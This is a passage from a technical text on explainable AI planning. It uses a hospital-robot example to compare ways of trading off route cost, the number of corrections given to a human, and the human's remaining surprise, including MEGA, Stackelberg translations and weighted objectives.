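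### Choosing the plan as well

None of the four methods can suggest that the hospital robot go by South to save a correction. Breadth-first search tests a particular plan, the hitting-set method rules out plans shorter than a particular length, and both of Sreedharan and Bercher's translations make the leader carry out a fixed list of actions. Breadth-first search already has a counterpart that chooses the plan as well, the planner MEGA. The Stackelberg translation could probably be extended in the same way, with four changes:

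- The leader would choose which ordinary actions to take, instead of following a fixed list.
- The translation would need a third copy of the facts, which starts from the robot's own initial state and which the corrections do not change. The leader could take an action only if it were possible in both this copy and the human's corrected model.
- The follower's limit would depend on the leader's plan. Every leader action after the first would give the follower one token, so a plan with nine actions would allow a reply with eight.
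- The solver would have to minimize the leader's total cost, with 1 for each ordinary action and c for each correction.

In the hospital, the leader could then give m and go by South. The follower would have eight actions, more than North takes, but could not go by North because the human still thinks it is blocked. The leader would therefore succeed at a cost of 9 + c and, as in the earlier methods, should prefer this to North with {n, m} if c is above 3. The follower would need 8 × 23 = 184 driving actions instead of 115, because the translation must allow for the longest plan the leader may choose.

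Existing software may be able to do the minimization. The Stackelberg planner in the 2026 test finds the set of best available trade-offs between the leader's cost and the follower's cost. But it was slow on the problems with the most actions, and this extension would add more actions.

Another possibility is to replace the planning software with a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, the kind of logical formula used in the complexity proof, and give it the formula from that proof. Sreedharan and colleagues suggested this in 2022 for explaining a fixed plan. For the solver to choose the plan as well, the formula would have to let it choose the robot's actions and require that they also work in the robot's own model. In 2026, Sreedharan and Bercher still listed quantified formulas as future work, even for a fixed plan.

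## One problem under every formulation

Changing the formulation can change the answer, whereas a faster solver only finds the same answer sooner. In the hospital example, the formulations together produce four different combinations of corridor and corrections. The table shows which combination each formulation produces when one correction is weighted the same as 1 unit of travel and when it is weighted the same as 4.

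| Formulation | Requirement | c = 1 (α = 1) | c = 4 (α = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain only | best plan for the robot, and looks best to the human | North, {n, m} | North, {n, m} |
| Comply only | possible for both, with nothing said | South, nothing said | South, nothing said |
| MEGA | possible for the robot, and looks best to the human | North, {n, m} | South, {m} |
| Expectation-aware, validity only | possible for both | North, {n} | South, nothing said |
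| Expectation-aware, optimality required | possible for the robot, and looks best to the human | North, {n, m} | South, {m} |

The first two formulations leave out c, the penalty for each correction. The other three switch corridors at c = 3, because going by North saves 3 units of travel but always requires one extra correction, n. In this example, requiring the plan to look optimal doesn't affect the choice of corridor, only whether the robot also says that Middle is blocked.

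### Why two of the formulations always agree

MEGA and the self-explaining planner with an optimality test make the same choices in the table, and they would do so at any other price. Both accept only plans that are valid in M_R and optimal in M_H + E. If α = 1/c, then for every such plan and explanation

C(π, M_R) + c × |E| = c × [|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C_min(M_R))] + C_min(M_R).

The left side is the total cost of the self-explaining plan, and the expression in square brackets is MEGA's score. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number and adding the same constant does not change their order. At c = 4, South with {m} has a MEGA score of 1.75 and a total cost of 4 × 1.75 + 6 = 13. North with {n, m} has a score of 2 and a total cost of 14.

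Total cost and MEGA score rank the plans in the same order, but the proportional differences between plans are not the same. A planner that guarantees a total cost within 10 per cent of the lowest could return North, since its cost of 14 is below the limit of 14.3. A planner that guarantees a MEGA score within 10 per cent of the lowest could not, since North's score of 2 is above the limit of 1.925. A designer who accepts approximate solutions to save time therefore has to decide which quantity to approximate.

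The equivalence also assumes that all corrections are penalized equally, that the human is right about action costs, and that the human learns only from messages. When these conditions hold, the two methods differ only in how they search. When the human can also learn by watching, the self-explaining planner has more options, because an ordinary action can replace a message.

### A price for the remaining surprise

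The general objective in the textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues covers all these cases. It adds up weighted costs for the plan, the communication and the remaining surprise. The book calls the weights α, β and γ, but its α multiplies the plan's cost and is not MEGA's trade-off weight. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, so we can set the first to 1. If the penalty is proportional to the excess cost that the human still sees, the objective becomes

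C(π, M_R) + c × |E| + λ × (C(π, M_H + E) − C_min(M_H + E)).

Here λ is the same penalty weight as w in the earlier example of soft explicability. That example fixed the penalty and varied the price of a correction. With c fixed at 4, the candidates are:

| Plan and corrections | Excess the human sees | Total cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, nothing said | 4 | 9 + 4λ | λ is below 1/3 |
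| North, {n} | 1 | 10 + λ | λ is between 1/3 and 3 |
| South, {m} | 0 | 13 | λ is above 3 |
| North, {n, m} | 0 | 14 | never |

Below 1/3, the robot leaves the human wondering why it didn't go by Middle. Between 1/3 and 3, it gives one correction that makes North look possible, which also saves 3 units of travel, though Middle still looks slightly better to the human. Above 3, it removes even that small surprise by giving m as its one correction instead and going back to the longer route.

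As the weight λ on surprise increases, the robot goes by South, then North, then South again. The remaining surprise falls from 4 to 1 to 0, but the travel cost doesn't move in one direction, so a designer who raises λ to make the robot easier to understand may also make it slower. Once the robot returns to South, the human approves of that route because of a false belief about North, whereas at λ = 2 they would have known that North was clear.

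The best choice for every combination of the two weights is:

| Plan and corrections | If λ is below 3 | If λ is above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| North, {n, m} | c below λ | c below 3 |
| North, {n} | c between λ and 3 + 3λ | never |
| South, {m} | never | c between 3 and 4λ |
| South, nothing said | c above 3 + 3λ | c above 4λ |

The earlier formulations are special cases of the joint problem. Setting λ to 0 gives expectation-aware planning with validity only, provided the plan must still look possible. A very high λ gives MEGA and its equivalent. For any given λ, the robot complies if c is high enough. If c is below both λ and 3, the robot takes its own best route and explains it fully.

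*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) keeps the looser definition of an explanation, under which n alone explains North. The three-term objective adds a way to decide whether removing the last unit of surprise is worth another correction.

### The shape of the penalty

The penalty need not be proportional to the cost difference. In the textbook's rescue example, Sreedharan and colleagues use an exponential function of that difference, set all three weights to 1 and assign a cost of 50 to a correction. With these settings, the robot clears the rubble and gives no explanation.

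With the same figures, the hospital robot would go by North and give n, for a total of 6 + 50 + e¹ ≈ 58.7. South with {m} totals 60, and South with nothing said totals about 63.6, because an excess of 4 now adds e⁴ ≈ 54.6. With a proportional penalty and λ = 1, South with nothing said would total only 13 and easily be the best choice.

An exponential penalty makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. Converting the costs from minutes to half-minutes doubles every cost, including that of a correction. North with {n} then comes to 12 + 100 + e² ≈ 119.4 and South with {m} to 18 + 100 + 1 = 119, so the robot switches from North to South even though only the unit has changed. A proportional penalty doesn't have this problem, because all its terms double together.

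A penalty for surprise is easier to use than a strict requirement when the planner can't find the human's cheapest plan, as can happen with the systems in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*. The planner could still get a lower bound on the surprise by comparing the robot's plan with the best alternative it has found, but it couldn't certify that no surprise remains, which the strict requirement would need.

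The third term can also measure something other than explicability. For legibility, Sreedharan and colleagues replace it with the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's true goal, or to another part of its model, after the first k steps. The printed formula adds this probability to a total that the planner minimizes, which would favor plans that obscure the robot's goal or model, so the term needs a negative weight. For predictability, they suggest that, besides facts about its model, the robot could announce commitments, such as the order in which it will reach certain points.

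### Setting the weights

A designer may find c easier to set than α, because c is in the same units as the plan's cost. The designer decides how many extra minutes of travel are worth sending one message fewer. The proportional penalty weight λ has no unit. If λ is 1, a minute that looks wasted to the human counts as much as a minute the robot actually loses.

The value of c depends on both bandwidth and the person's effort. Suppose the hospital requires plans to look optimal, and c for a correction is 4, with 3 units for a slow radio link and 1 for a nurse's attention. A better radio could reduce c to nearly 1, and the robot would switch to North. If the radio accounted for only 0.5 and the nurse's attention for 3.5, the robot would keep taking South however good the connection was.

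When a link can carry only a fixed number of messages, a limit represents this better than a penalty. In this version of the problem, a limit of one correction yields South with {m}, whatever the value of c. Limits can also produce reasonable compromises that no weighted sum would yield.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggested setting α from people's requests for explanations, but these requests are probably more informative about λ, since people mostly ask when a plan looks suboptimal. In the rescue study, people requested explanations for such plans roughly 45 percentage points more often than for plans that looked optimal.

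As a rough illustration, suppose each additional request makes the hospital robot give m, which adds 4 to its total. Visible surprise then adds 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 on average. The total is 10.8 for South with nothing said, 11.8 for North with {n} and 13 for South with {m}, so the robot should go by South and wait to be asked. The study was too small to set a real robot's weights. The calculation also assumes that anyone who doesn't ask is satisfied, and it applies the same penalty to an excess of 1 as to an excess of 4. A designer would need request rates for several sizes of excess to find how the penalty varies with the excess.

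Averaging over people can give a weight that suits nobody. Suppose c = 4 and the people in the hospital fall into two groups, as those in the rescue study seemed to, with λ = 5 for the cautious group and λ = 0.2 for the relaxed one. The best plan for both groups is South, with the explanation m for the cautious group and no explanation for the relaxed one. But if the robot uses the average weight, 2.6, it goes by North and explains only n.

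A request is also ambiguous because it may mean that the robot has the wrong M_H. Someone who asks about a plan that should look optimal to them may be very sensitive to surprise, or may believe something the robot doesn't know about. Asking people to choose between complete offers would separate the weights better:

- Preferring North with {n, m} to South with {m} implies that c is below 3.
- Preferring North with {n} to South with {m} implies that λ is below 3.
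- Preferring South with nothing said to North with {n} implies that c is above 3 + 3λ.

Another approach described by Sreedharan and colleagues does not use M_H. A program trained on people's labels predicts whether a step in a plan will make sense to someone who has received a given set of messages. The planner can require every step to make sense, or include the predicted score in its objective. The predictions are useful only if the people who labeled the steps think much like the person the robot will work with.

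### What counting corrections misses

Suppose the human can confirm at a glance that Middle is blocked, so m costs 1 while n still costs 4. South with {m} now costs 10 and North with {n} costs 10 + λ, so North with {n} is never best when λ is above 0. The robot says nothing if λ is below 1/4 and gives m if λ is above 1/4. If m and n had both cost 4, the robot would have taken North for every λ between 1/3 and 3.

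Some penalties matter more than others, though. If the plan must look optimal, the choice is between South with {m} and North with {n, m}. Both include m, so its penalty doesn't affect the choice, and the robot goes by North whenever the penalty for n is less than 3. A designer should therefore take the most care when setting penalties for corrections that only some of the good candidates need.

*Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) considers people who hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. An explanation can change the probability of a fact, add a fact, add a rule or delete a rule. Each type of change has its own cost, meant to reflect the effort a person needs to take it in, and the total cost is the sum over all the changes.

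In an example based on one from Tang and colleagues, an agent thinks the ground is probably wet because rain and a sprinkler each have a probability of 0.7 and either would wet it. The human gives rain a probability of only 0.3 and doesn't know about the sprinkler. The agent can raise the human's probability of rain to 0.7, which is one change, or add the fact that the sprinkler is probably on and the rule that sprinklers wet the ground, which is two. If every change costs 1, the agent should mention the rain. If changing a probability costs more than adding a fact and a rule together, it should mention the sprinkler. Tang and colleagues search for the explanation with the lowest total cost, but they explain a conclusion and don't also choose a plan.

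Weighting corrections by type still treats an explanation as a sum of separate parts. The progressive explanations of Zhang and Zakershahrak depend instead on how much the human's expectations change along the way, so a longer explanation can rank above a shorter one. Correction m alone changes the cost of the plan the human expects by 4, while n followed by m changes it by only 1, which makes the longer explanation less disruptive. If each unit of change adds e to the total cost, South with {m} costs 9 + c + 4e and North with {n, m} costs 6 + 2c + e. The value of c above which South is better then rises from 3 to 3 + 3e.

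This result depends on how effort is measured. If effort is the number of actions that change in the expected plan, the two explanations tie, because each replaces one trip down a corridor with another. Chakraborti and colleagues mention another burden, the distance between the robot's plan and the best plan in the human's original model. Even after a complete explanation, a person may find it harder to accept a plan they had thought impossible than one they had thought slow.

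Other proposals concern the level of detail. Vasileiou and colleagues introduce several cost functions to represent preferences between explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues describe explanations that use simplified versions of the robot's model, adding only the concepts needed to answer a person's question. A set of such models could also include the complexity of each concept, so the planner could look for the simplest explanation and not just the shortest.

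Research on explaining other AI systems has a similar problem. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), researchers often measure mental effort by the number of attributes in an explanation. One alternative counts the visual "chunks" a person must process in a chart. The paper also warns that oversimplified explanations erode trust, an effect that counting corrections does not measure.

Its main criticism is that these methods optimize one explanation at a time and don't account for people's ability to build up knowledge. The hospital objective has the same limitation. If plans must look optimal and c is 4, South with {m} is best for one trip, with a total cost of 13 compared with 14 for North. But the human needs to hear each correction only once, so two trips cost 2 × 9 + 4 = 22 by South and 2 × 6 + 8 = 20 by North. Over k trips, North is better if c is below 3k, provided the human remembers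 the corrections and the corridors don't change.
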